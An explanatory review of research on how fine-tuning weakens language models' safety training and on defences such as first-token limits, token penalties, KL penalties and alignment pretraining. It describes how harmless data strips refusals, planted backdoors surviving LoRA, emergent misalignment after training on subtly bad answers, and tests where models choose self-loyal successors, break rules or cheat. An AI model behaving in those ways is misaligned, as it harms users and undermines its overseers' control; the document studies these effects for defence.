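Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, found almost no loss of safety when they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to sort news articles by topic. Harmful answers rose from 7% to 8% on one safety benchmark and fell slightly on two others. The learning rate, 3 × 10⁻⁵, was low for LoRA but high enough to raise accuracy on the new task from 83.2% to 90.9%. Training a model to name topics is also less likely to change how it replies to requests than training it on Alpaca. However, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model lost about half its jailbreak resistance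 when Joshi and colleagues trained it on bar exam questions.

### Refusals depend on the first few tokens

Qi and colleagues trace the weakness to the way safety training works. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96% of its replies to the harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base version of Llama 2, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time. When the researchers started its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", the figure fell to 2.1%. The base model had already learned in pretraining that people who begin with a refusal seldom go on to help.

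Safety training can therefore succeed by making a few opening words more likely and changing little else. When the researchers compared the aligned and base models' predictions token by token along harmful answers, the KL divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later. Ordinary training gives a model little reason to learn more than this. People don't naturally write demonstrations that start to help with a crime and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that nearly always opens with a refusal seldom produces such a response either, so it is rarely trained to recover from a harmful opening.

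Harmless data can disturb these openings indirectly. A chat model assigns high probability to starting a helpful reply with a phrase such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", whereas a demonstration from a database course starts with the query. Qi and colleagues found that the gradients were largest at the first few tokens, as expected when the targets are so improbable. Most of the safety loss came early in training. After 10 of more than 600 steps, the rate of harmful answers had reached 13.6% for models trained on database queries and 22.1% for those trained on summaries. The researchers suggest that large corrections to the friendly openings also disrupt the refusals, but they did not test this directly.

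### Limiting change at the start of a response

If the first tokens matter most, a developer could restrict change there and leave the rest of the response free. Qi and colleagues replaced the SFT loss with

loss = −Σₜ (2/βₜ) log σ(βₜ log rₜ)

Here rₜ is the current model's probability for the demonstration token at position t, divided by the aligned model's probability for it. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and βₜ sets how strongly the loss resists change at that position. The gradient is the ordinary SFT gradient for each token, multiplied by

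weight = 2 / (1 + rₜ^βₜ)

At the start of training every rₜ is 1, so every weight is 1 and the method is identical to SFT. If training then raises a token's probability from 0.1 to 0.4, rₜ becomes 4, and the weight falls to 0.12 with βₜ = 2 but only to 0.93 with βₜ = 0.1. The researchers set βₜ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. An early token therefore soon loses most of its influence on the model, while later tokens keep almost all of theirs. Proximal SFT instead cuts off a token's influence abruptly.

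| New task for Llama 2 | Harmful answers: before / SFT / first-token limits | Task score: before / SFT / first-token limits |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation summaries | 1.5% / 23.4% / 3.2% | 25.5 / 51.7 / 50.1 |
| Database queries | 1.5% / 15.4% / 3.2% | 14.9 / 99.1 / 98.5 |
| Grade-school mathematics | 1.5% / 3.3% / 2.0% | 25.5 / 41.7 / 37.4 |

The limits preserved most of the model's safety and reduced the improvement from fine-tuning only slightly, except in mathematics, where they removed about a quarter of it. Applying the strong limit (βₜ = 2) to every token lowered mathematics accuracy to 2.1%, well below its level before training.

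On harmless data, however, most of the protection came from raising the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps. The researchers had added this warm-up because the limits have no effect until the model starts to change. When they gave ordinary SFT the same warm-up, the rate of harmful answers reached only 3.8% after training on summaries and 3.3% after training on database queries, with no loss of performance on either task. Without the warm-up, the new loss left the rate at 23.1% after training on summaries. These results support the view that large steps cause much of the damage. The limits made a much larger difference when the training data was harmful.

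Developers could also make the original safety training less shallow. Qi and colleagues gave Llama 2 extra training on 256 harmful requests, in which half of the responses began to comply and then refused. They mixed in the model's own answers to ordinary requests to keep its other behaviour unchanged. The model's win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. When they then applied ordinary SFT without a warm-up, the rate of harmful answers was only 2.1% after training on summaries and 3.8% after training on database queries. Scores on these new tasks were as good as without the extra training.

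### Holding refusal words, weights or judgements steady

Safety-token regularisation, the method that Bach and Tran propose, protects particular words at every position instead of protecting the first positions. They chose words common in refusals, such as "I" and "cannot", and added a penalty to the SFT loss:

penalty = (λ/T) Σₜ Σₖ (original logit of word k at t − current logit of word k at t)²

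T is the number of tokens in the example. The penalty barely affected how well the model fitted Alpaca, with the loss on held-out examples rising from 0.79 to 0.80 or 0.81, depending on λ. But a word's probability can change even if its logit stays fixed, because it also depends on the logits of the other words. For example, if "I" has a probability of 0.9 and the only other possible word has 0.1, raising the other word's logit by 3 cuts the probability of "I" to 0.31 without incurring any penalty.

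Randomly chosen words also improved safety, and Bach and Tran have no firm explanation for this. The penalty may mainly make training more stable. On eight commonsense tests, ordinary LoRA averaged 66.8% at rank 16 but only 50.8% at rank 32, which suggests that the rank 32 run was unstable. With the penalty, the averages were 67.8% at rank 16 and 67.5% at rank 32.

Wang and colleagues' method, PACT, identifies the 50 tokens whose probabilities in replies to harmful requests rise most between the base and aligned models. The top ten include "I", "cannot", "but" and the comma. To check that these tokens matter, the researchers added 5 to the logits of all 50 in Qwen2.5 7B. Harmful answers fell from 33.5% to 0.5%, while raising the logits of random tokens made no real difference. During fine-tuning, PACT applies a KL penalty to the 50 tokens alone, with more weight on those whose probabilities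 rose most.

A third method, AWARE, does not depend on particular words. In *Alignment-Aware Model Adaptation via Feedback-Guided Optimization*, Bhatt, Chinchure and colleagues (2026) have the model write four responses to each training prompt, which another language model scores for safety. The update combines two gradients:

update = (1 − β) × SFT gradient + λβ × safety gradient

The safety gradient makes the better-scoring responses more likely. The weight β is meant to be small when all four responses are safe and large when they are unsafe or inconsistent, so the method intervenes mainly where there is a problem. If all four score very badly, the model learns to refuse that prompt.

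Some earlier protections restrict how the weights can change. Safe LoRA uses the difference between the aligned and base models' weights to define which directions of change are safe, and projects LoRA's update onto them. This amounts to freezing the other directions rather than individual weights. The table compares these methods on harmless data only. Its rows come from different tests, so the percentages are not comparable between models.

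| Method | Model and new data | Harmful answers: ordinary fine-tuning / protected | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-token regularisation | Llama 3.1 8B, Alpaca | 13.8% / 3.1% | About a third more time per step, measured on Llama 2 |
| PACT | Qwen2.5 7B, news topics | 8.0% / 6.0% | 2.3 points of task accuracy |
| AWARE | Llama 3.2 1B, Alpaca | 71.5% / 22.3% | Four extra responses and their scoring for every prompt |
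| Safe LoRA | Llama 3.1 8B, Alpaca | 13.8% / 8.5% | 1.7 points on news topics with Qwen2.5 7B |

PACT had almost nothing to protect in this test, so a developer using it would have lost 2.3 points of accuracy for very little benefit. The main evidence for PACT comes from tests where the training data included harmful examples, in which it preserved safety more consistently than the alternatives.

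The AWARE result is hard to interpret because the comparison doesn't include a score for the model before fine-tuning. In tests by Wang and colleagues, the same 1-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers to 3.5% to 16% of prompts before fine-tuning, so much of the 71.5% probably reflects safety lost during fine-tuning. AWARE also needs a trustworthy judge, since the model learns whatever the judge rewards.

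In that comparison, Qi and colleagues' first-token limits did slightly better than AWARE on safety, with 18.5% harmful answers. But they scored 68.7 for factual quality, compared with 74.2 for ordinary fine-tuning and 76.7 for AWARE. The limits may also work poorly for some models. In a test by Wang and colleagues that included harmful data, Qwen2.5 7B learned no mathematics under the limits and finished at 56.0% accuracy, compared with 81.7% under ordinary SFT.

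Restricting changes to the weights has had mixed results. SaLoRA, which also tries to preserve safety-related patterns from the original model, kept harmful answers to 2.9% in the Llama 3.1 test. When the training data included harmful examples, Safe LoRA preserved refusals in Llama 3.1 8B, but Gemma 2 9B lost most of its refusals. AsFT, which penalises weight changes that leave a region believed to be safe, did worse on Llama 3.1 8B than no protection. Many changes to the weights can produce the same change in outputs, so a method that blocks some of them may still allow others.

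### Narrow training that changes behaviour broadly

Besides weakening refusals, fine-tuning can introduce new harmful behaviour. In 2025, Betley and others reported that training a model on one narrow kind of subtly bad answer, such as insecure code, could make it give harmful or hostile answers to unrelated everyday questions, which they called emergent misalignment.

Forgetting the earlier safety training is a possible explanation, but probably not the main one. In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on answers about code, law, medicine and security, then tested it on general questions. They counted a reply as misaligned if a judge model found it coherent but scored it below 30 out of 100 for alignment. At most 1.3% of replies were misaligned after training on sound answers, compared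 with between 4% and 26% after training on subtly bad answers on the same subjects. Forgetting alone would not explain such a large gap. Another explanation, which they cite from Soligo and others, is that a model's weights have to change less for it to become bad in general than for it to become bad in only one field.

The researchers then compared protections that a company could build into its fine-tuning service. One penalised KL divergence from the original model, computed on the new training data. Another, LDIFS, penalised the squared change in the model's internal features at every fifth layer. A third mixed in 5% ordinary, harmless conversations.

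They also tried two methods that supply the bad trait from outside during training, so that training is less likely to build it into the weights. One adds a direction associated with the trait (a "persona vector") to the model's internal activity. The other, inoculation prompting, instructs the model to behave badly. The vector and the instruction are both removed before the model is used.

To measure each protection's side effects, they fine-tuned models on three harmless tasks. The first was algebra with the meanings of the operators swapped, so a plus sign might mean multiplication. The second was answering questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. The third was grade-school mathematics, which a 3-billion-parameter model learned by reinforcement learning. The table shows misaligned answers averaged over the four subjects, and swapped-algebra results averaged over three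 levels of difficulty.

| Method | Misaligned answers | Swapped algebra | Faroese | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 66.3% |
| No protection | 18.8% | 34.0% | 41.6% | 90.7% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 0.3% | 44.6% | 87.7% |
| Feature penalty | 18.8% | 34.0% | 39.5% | not tested |
| Random safe data | 2.2% | 33.9% | 40.9% | 91.3% |
| Selected safe data | 1.0% | 35.7% | 40.3% | not tested |
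| Persona vector | 0.8% | 35.3% | 48.8% | 38.3% |
| Inoculation prompt | 11.5% | 35.6% | 43.0% | 91.0% |

The KL penalty prevented most of the misalignment but also stopped the model from learning the swapped algebra at all. Like other KL penalties on the new data, it limited intended changes as well as harmful ones. The complete failure to learn is still surprising. If the original model is certain of the usual answer, and the penalty is the KL divergence from its predictions to the new ones, the researchers' coefficient of 0.1 gives the lowest total loss when the new answer has a probability of about 91%. The scaling of the penalty or the length of training may have made it stronger than this suggests. The penalty did no harm in Faroese, so Kaczér and colleagues leave open how often it would obstruct real tasks. They also cite evidence that its protection is fragile once training continues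 without it.

The feature penalty had almost no effect across a hundredfold range of strengths. The model learned the bad answers as readily as it did without the penalty. The strongest setting was probably still too weak to constrain the model, so the result does not rule out feature penalties in general.

Mixing in safe data works much like replay. To find the most useful examples, the researchers compared the aligned model with models they had deliberately misaligned on other subjects. They scored each example by

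score = (misaligned models' loss − aligned model's loss) / (aligned model's loss + ε)

where ε is a small constant that stops examples with a very low loss from dominating. A high score marks a response that the aligned model finds natural and the misaligned ones do not. Many of the top examples were refusals, which made the model's general answers less coherent, so the researchers removed them. The remaining examples reduced misalignment by about 95% without hindering either of the harmless tasks on which they tested this version.

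The persona vector was slightly more effective, but it ruined reinforcement learning in mathematics, where the model has to earn rewards with answers it writes while the added trait is influencing it. Inoculation prompting avoided that problem but left more than half of the misalignment in the 7-billion-parameter model.

Kaczér and colleagues conclude that selected safe data is the best protection overall, but in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct it reduced misalignment less than two other methods did. Unprotected training produced 30.3% misaligned answers, compared with 4.5% with selected data, 2.8% with the KL penalty and 0.6% with the persona vector. Raising the share of safe data to 50% reduced misalignment further but required ten times as much extra training. Small differences between the best methods may not be reliable, because most scores come from single runs and there were only eight general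 questions, each asked in three formats.

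## Does staying close to the pretrained model preserve unwanted behaviour?

Methods that prevent forgetting can preserve harmful behaviour along with useful behaviour. A penalty on distance from a pretrained model applies to every change in its predictions, including changes the developer wants. Pretrained models imitate web text, which includes falsehoods, offensive comments, private information about people and buggy code (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023, *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*). A developer who wants an honest and polite assistant needs the model to stop imitating some of this text. Protecting refusals did not raise this problem, because the reference model had already had safety training.

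Freezing has a similar drawback. In *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, Luong and Chen (2026) report that LoRA fine-tuning on clean data often fails to remove behaviour deliberately planted in a pretrained model, while full fine-tuning can partly overwrite it.

### How much of a bad habit a penalty keeps

Suppose a developer applies a KL penalty to the same prompts as the demonstrations. For one prompt, let d(y) be the share of demonstrations that give response y, r(y) the reference model's probability for it, and q(y) the trained model's. With a penalty coefficient c,

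total loss = −Σ d(y) log q(y) + c × D(r ‖ q)

The divergence equals Σ r(y) log r(y) − Σ r(y) log q(y), and training cannot change the first of these sums. Dropping it leaves

−Σ (d(y) + c r(y)) log q(y)

This is the ordinary loss for imitating a mixture of the two sources. It is lowest when the model's probabilities match the mixture, and since the weights add up to 1 + c,

q(y) = (d(y) + c r(y)) / (1 + c)

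If the reference model gives a bad response 20% of the time, the demonstrations never do, and the penalty weight c is 0.25, the trained model still gives it 0.25 × 0.20 / 1.25 = 4% of the time. Longer training doesn't help, because the loss is lowest at 4%. To get below 1%, the developer would have to reduce c to about 0.05. At c = 0.25, the penalty has the same effect as replay in which the reference model's own answers to these prompts make up a fifth of the training examples.

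The order of the two distributions matters a great deal. D(r ‖ q) grows without limit as the trained model's probability for the bad response approaches zero. The KL penalty in InstructGPT's reinforcement learning used the opposite order, D(q ‖ r), which is only log(1/0.8) = 0.22 nats when the bad response is removed entirely. With this order and the same c of 0.25, about 0.45% of responses are bad instead of 4%.

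If a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model covers only unrelated prompts, it need not preserve an unwanted habit. In that case the demonstrations and the penalty concern different predictions, so a model with enough capacity can satisfy both. InstructGPT's pretraining term, for example, applied to documents, not customers' requests. A model can predict how a rude forum thread will continue without being rude to a customer.

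In practice the two kinds of prediction are not fully separate, because the same weights produce both. A penalty on other prompts can also stop good behaviour from spreading. If the demonstrations teach honesty about finance and the penalty covers questions about medicine, it will keep the medical answers, including the false ones, close to what they were.

### Do models return to their pretrained behaviour?

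Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that pretrained behaviour tends to return even without a penalty for departing from the pretrained model. They call this tendency elasticity and divide it into "resistance" and "rebound". Resistance means that a pretrained model tends to keep its original behaviour. Rebound means that a more thoroughly aligned model reverts faster when it is later trained in the opposite direction.

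Their argument starts from data compression. A model that gives a token probability p can encode it in −log₂ p bits, so a token with probability 1/2 takes one bit and a token with probability 1/1,024 takes ten. Training a model to predict text is therefore equivalent to training it to compress text. Ji and colleagues treat pretraining and alignment as a single problem, in which one model of limited size has to compress both datasets. With |D₁| and |D₂| for the sizes of the pretraining and alignment data, and p₁ and p₂ for their distributions, the combined distribution is

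(|D₁| p₁ + |D₂| p₂) / (|D₁| + |D₂|)

This has the same form as the formula for the penalty, with c equal to the ratio of pretraining data to alignment data. Ji and colleagues then add a small third dataset to represent later fine-tuning. They prove that compression of both earlier datasets gets worse, and that it worsens faster for the alignment data by a factor roughly proportional to |D₁|/|D₂|. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the softer spring further.

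The proof assumes that the model learns from all the datasets together, but developers train on them one after another. McCloskey and Cohen's experiments with sums showed how much this difference can matter. Taken literally, the formula also implies that SFT has almost no effect. For a model pretrained on 3 trillion tokens and fine-tuned on the 10 million in Alpaca, it would give the demonstrations a weight of about 1 in 300,000, yet such fine-tuning visibly changes how a model responds.

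To test whether models resist moving away from their pretrained behaviour, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and Llama 3 8B on three datasets, saving three checkpoints in each run. They then trained later checkpoints on responses from earlier ones, and earlier checkpoints on responses from later ones. Training on the earlier checkpoint's responses gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, though some differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The two directions also used different target text. If earlier checkpoints write more predictable responses, training on those responses would give a lower loss even without any pull toward the pretrained model.

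In the test for rebound, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B were trained first on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of good behaviour, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Good behaviour meant writing positive film reviews in one task and answering safely in the other. Models that had seen more good examples began the second stage with better scores, but their scores fell faster and ended lower. Scores levelled off after the initial drop.

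Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the initial drop was steeper in the larger ones. It was also steeper in checkpoints of TinyLlama, a small open model, that had seen more pretraining data, from 2 to 3 trillion tokens. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model also showed rebound. But larger models usually forget less of their general abilities. Both patterns would fit the theory if larger models retain pretraining more strongly and alignment less strongly.

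### Is "resistance" more than a ratio of data?

Ji and colleagues also found rebound when they trained models on negative reviews first and positive ones afterwards. Whatever causes rebound would therefore undo training in bad behaviour as readily as training in good behaviour, so their results don't support reading "resistance" as a force that opposes alignment in particular.

Known effects of fine-tuning could also explain part of the results. A model with more safety training gives unsafe responses a lower probability, so training on them produces larger gradients and a faster initial fall in safety. This would not explain why the model ends up less safe than one with less safety training. The effect of more pretraining may be a form of the fragility that Springer and colleagues found with random noise. Such noise does not tend to move a model back toward its pretrained behaviour.

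Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, found that a small amount of later data can overturn a much larger amount of earlier data on the same subject. Volume is therefore not decisive, although *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) attributes resistance to the imbalance between the volumes of pretraining and alignment data.

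Researchers invented a world in which a model assigns ships to trade routes, either by following a charter of rules or by maximising profit. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with roughly 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow the charter. After general instruction tuning, they fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. In new cases where the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples with cases that favoured profit over the charter, the figure fell to 13%.

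Those 164 examples contained between 45,000 and 80,000 tokens, depending on which of the paper's two figures is correct, so the charter documents contained at least 2,000 times as many. The reverse experiment gave a weaker result. A model trained on documents about profit chose profit 92% of the time before training on the same number of conflicting examples, and 46% of the time afterwards. Across three models, changes in the fine-tuning mixture affected behaviour more than large changes in the number of midtraining tokens did.

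A defender of the data-ratio account could reply that only the 164 examples showed which motive should win, because the other 8,028 didn't address it. That is reasonable, but it counts only the examples that closely match the decision instead of the total volume of data. Timing and format evidently matter as well. The model trained with the conflicting examples still described and endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before, so what it had learned from the documents had not disappeared.

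Ordinary SFT has no term that pulls a model back toward pretraining. Old behaviour can still return because it was only suppressed, because later examples favour it, or because further training disturbs the behaviour that replaced it. Resistance is therefore better understood as a description of these results than as a single mechanism.

### Labelling bad text during pretraining

One solution for developers who want to stay close to the pretrained model is to pretrain a better one. Korbak and colleagues tried this with 124-million-parameter models, each trained on 3.3 billion tokens. A program scored every sentence for offensive content or personal information, or every line of Python code for violations of a style guide. In the most successful method, conditional training, they put a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence or line according to its score. The model learned to predict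 both kinds of text, and they started with the "good" marker when generating text.

For offensive content, conditional training lowered the average score, a classifier's estimate of the probability that a text is toxic, from 0.0141 to 0.0011. To compare it with later fine-tuning, Korbak and colleagues also pretrained models in the ordinary way on half or nine-tenths of the data and introduced the markers only for the rest. For personal information, the score was 0.0013 with markers throughout, 0.0018 with markers in the second half and 0.0023 with markers in the last tenth. Even a tenth is much more than the 0.2% to 1.6% of the training budget used for fine-tuning in the instruction-tuned models they cite for comparison.

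Conditional training roughly preserved performance on language tests, but it lowered performance on programming problems and reduced the variety of words in the model's text. It also left the models open to attack, with scores getting worse through all ten rounds when another model searched for prompts that would produce bad text. These were very small models that continued documents, so the results don't show how well the benefit would survive SFT in a modern assistant.

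Better pretraining lowers r, the reference model's rate of bad responses in the penalty formula. If r falls from 20% to 2%, the same penalty with c = 0.25 gives the fine-tuned model a bad-response rate of 0.4% instead of 4%.

### Pretraining on text about AI behaviour

A more recent paper, *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether training a model on text about badly behaved AI systems makes it more likely to behave badly itself. It compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on 500 billion tokens of web text followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. One model had ordinary data, and another had data with most text about AI removed. The data for the other two included synthetic stories, articles and papers, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems chose harmful actions (for one model) or responsible ones (for the other).

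The researchers then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, such as whether to make a successor loyal to its developers or to itself. The table shows how often each model chose the harmful action before any SFT. They had written synthetic documents to match the first set of questions but not the second.

| Pretraining data | Questions with matching documents | Questions without matching documents |
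|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Harmful AI behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Responsible AI behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

Part of the difference remained after all four models went through SFT on 2.15 million conversations and then preference training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with responsible examples chose the harmful action 9% of the time on the first set of questions, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary data. Adding the documents only at the very end of pretraining worked nearly as well, with less than a tenth as many documents. In that version, half of the final billion tokens were new documents and half were replayed from midtraining.

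This does not prove that pretrained values persist. The safety examples in SFT mainly concerned misuse and toxic language, so they did little to train the model on the deception and power-seeking in the questions. After SFT and preference training, the model pretrained on text about harmful AI chose harmful actions less often than the model pretrained on ordinary data. If pretrained values simply persisted, it would have chosen harmful actions more often. The models also only had to choose between two written options, which is much easier than behaving well over a long task.

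In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a test of the same documents on a model similar in size to the company's reasoning model o4-mini. The researchers trained one copy on about 340 million tokens of responsible examples, a second on the same amount of harmful examples, and a third on neither. All three then went through SFT and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning, without safety training.

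On the original scenario questions, the models still ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller. In more realistic conversations, the two models trained on the documents scored about the same on most tests, and at least as well as the third model. On tests of rule-breaking and cheating during longer tasks, the three models did not differ significantly on average. OpenAI has no firm explanation, but suggests that training on either kind of document about alignment may make the subject more salient to a model. The researchers caution that using more documents, using other kinds of documents or adding them earlier in training might work better.

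Training on documents before SFT can still affect what a model learns from it. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models with identical alignment fine-tuning could adopt different values if they had first been trained on different descriptions of intended behaviour. Baines and colleagues found a similar but limited effect. When fine-tuning demonstrated five of the charter's seven rules, earlier training on documents about the charter raised GLM-4.5-Air's compliance with the other two from 19% to 53%. The gain was smaller when the documents described those two rules without showing anyone following them. With another model, the documents raised compliance with the charter by 34 points after SFT but by only 8 after reinforcement learning without written reasoning.

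The point in pretraining at which safety measures begin may also matter. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) compared starting measures such as removing or rephrasing harmful text after 0%, 20% or 60% of pretraining. With standard text generation, starting at 20% or 60% often gave the most robust models, and the benefit was clearest after later fine-tuning on harmless data.

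### What moving away from the pretrained model would lose

Staying close to the pretrained model also preserves useful behaviour, so a developer shouldn't necessarily move as far from it as possible. Human text contains knowledge, many ways of answering a question, and examples of people being honest, careful and kind. Llama 2's refusals, for example, build on a pattern that the base model learned from such text. The penalty formula preserves good responses in the same proportion as bad ones. If the reference model gives a correct but unusual answer 20% of the time and the annotators never do, setting c to 0.25 keeps that answer at 4%.

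A penalty can also limit how much unwanted behaviour a model learns from its demonstrations. Suppose annotators flatter the user in 10% of their responses and the reference model does so in 2%. After SFT, the model would flatter the user in 10% of its responses without a penalty and 8.4% with c = 0.25. In Kaczér and colleagues' experiments, where the demonstrations were much worse than the reference model, a KL penalty prevented most of the misalignment.

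Models can learn useful things even from bad text. In Korbak and colleagues' experiments, removing the documents with the most unwanted content reduced bad output, but on two of the three tasks it also reduced general ability more than any other method did. In *Alignment Pretraining*, removing text about AI helped much less than adding examples of responsible behaviour. Many of these examples describe an AI system that considers a harmful action and rejects it, and a model that has never encountered such a choice may not recognise one.

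Developers can therefore be selective about what they preserve. They can use an aligned model as the reference, or apply the penalty only to prompts that the pretrained model handles well. They can also sample the reference model's responses, discard the bad ones and replay the rest. In the example with 20% bad responses, a filter that caught nine in ten of them would reduce their share of the replay data to about 2.4%, and the trained model would give a bad response about 0.5% of the time instead of 4%. Such a filter is easier to build for insults than for plausible falsehoods, which a classifier may be no better at recognising than the model is.
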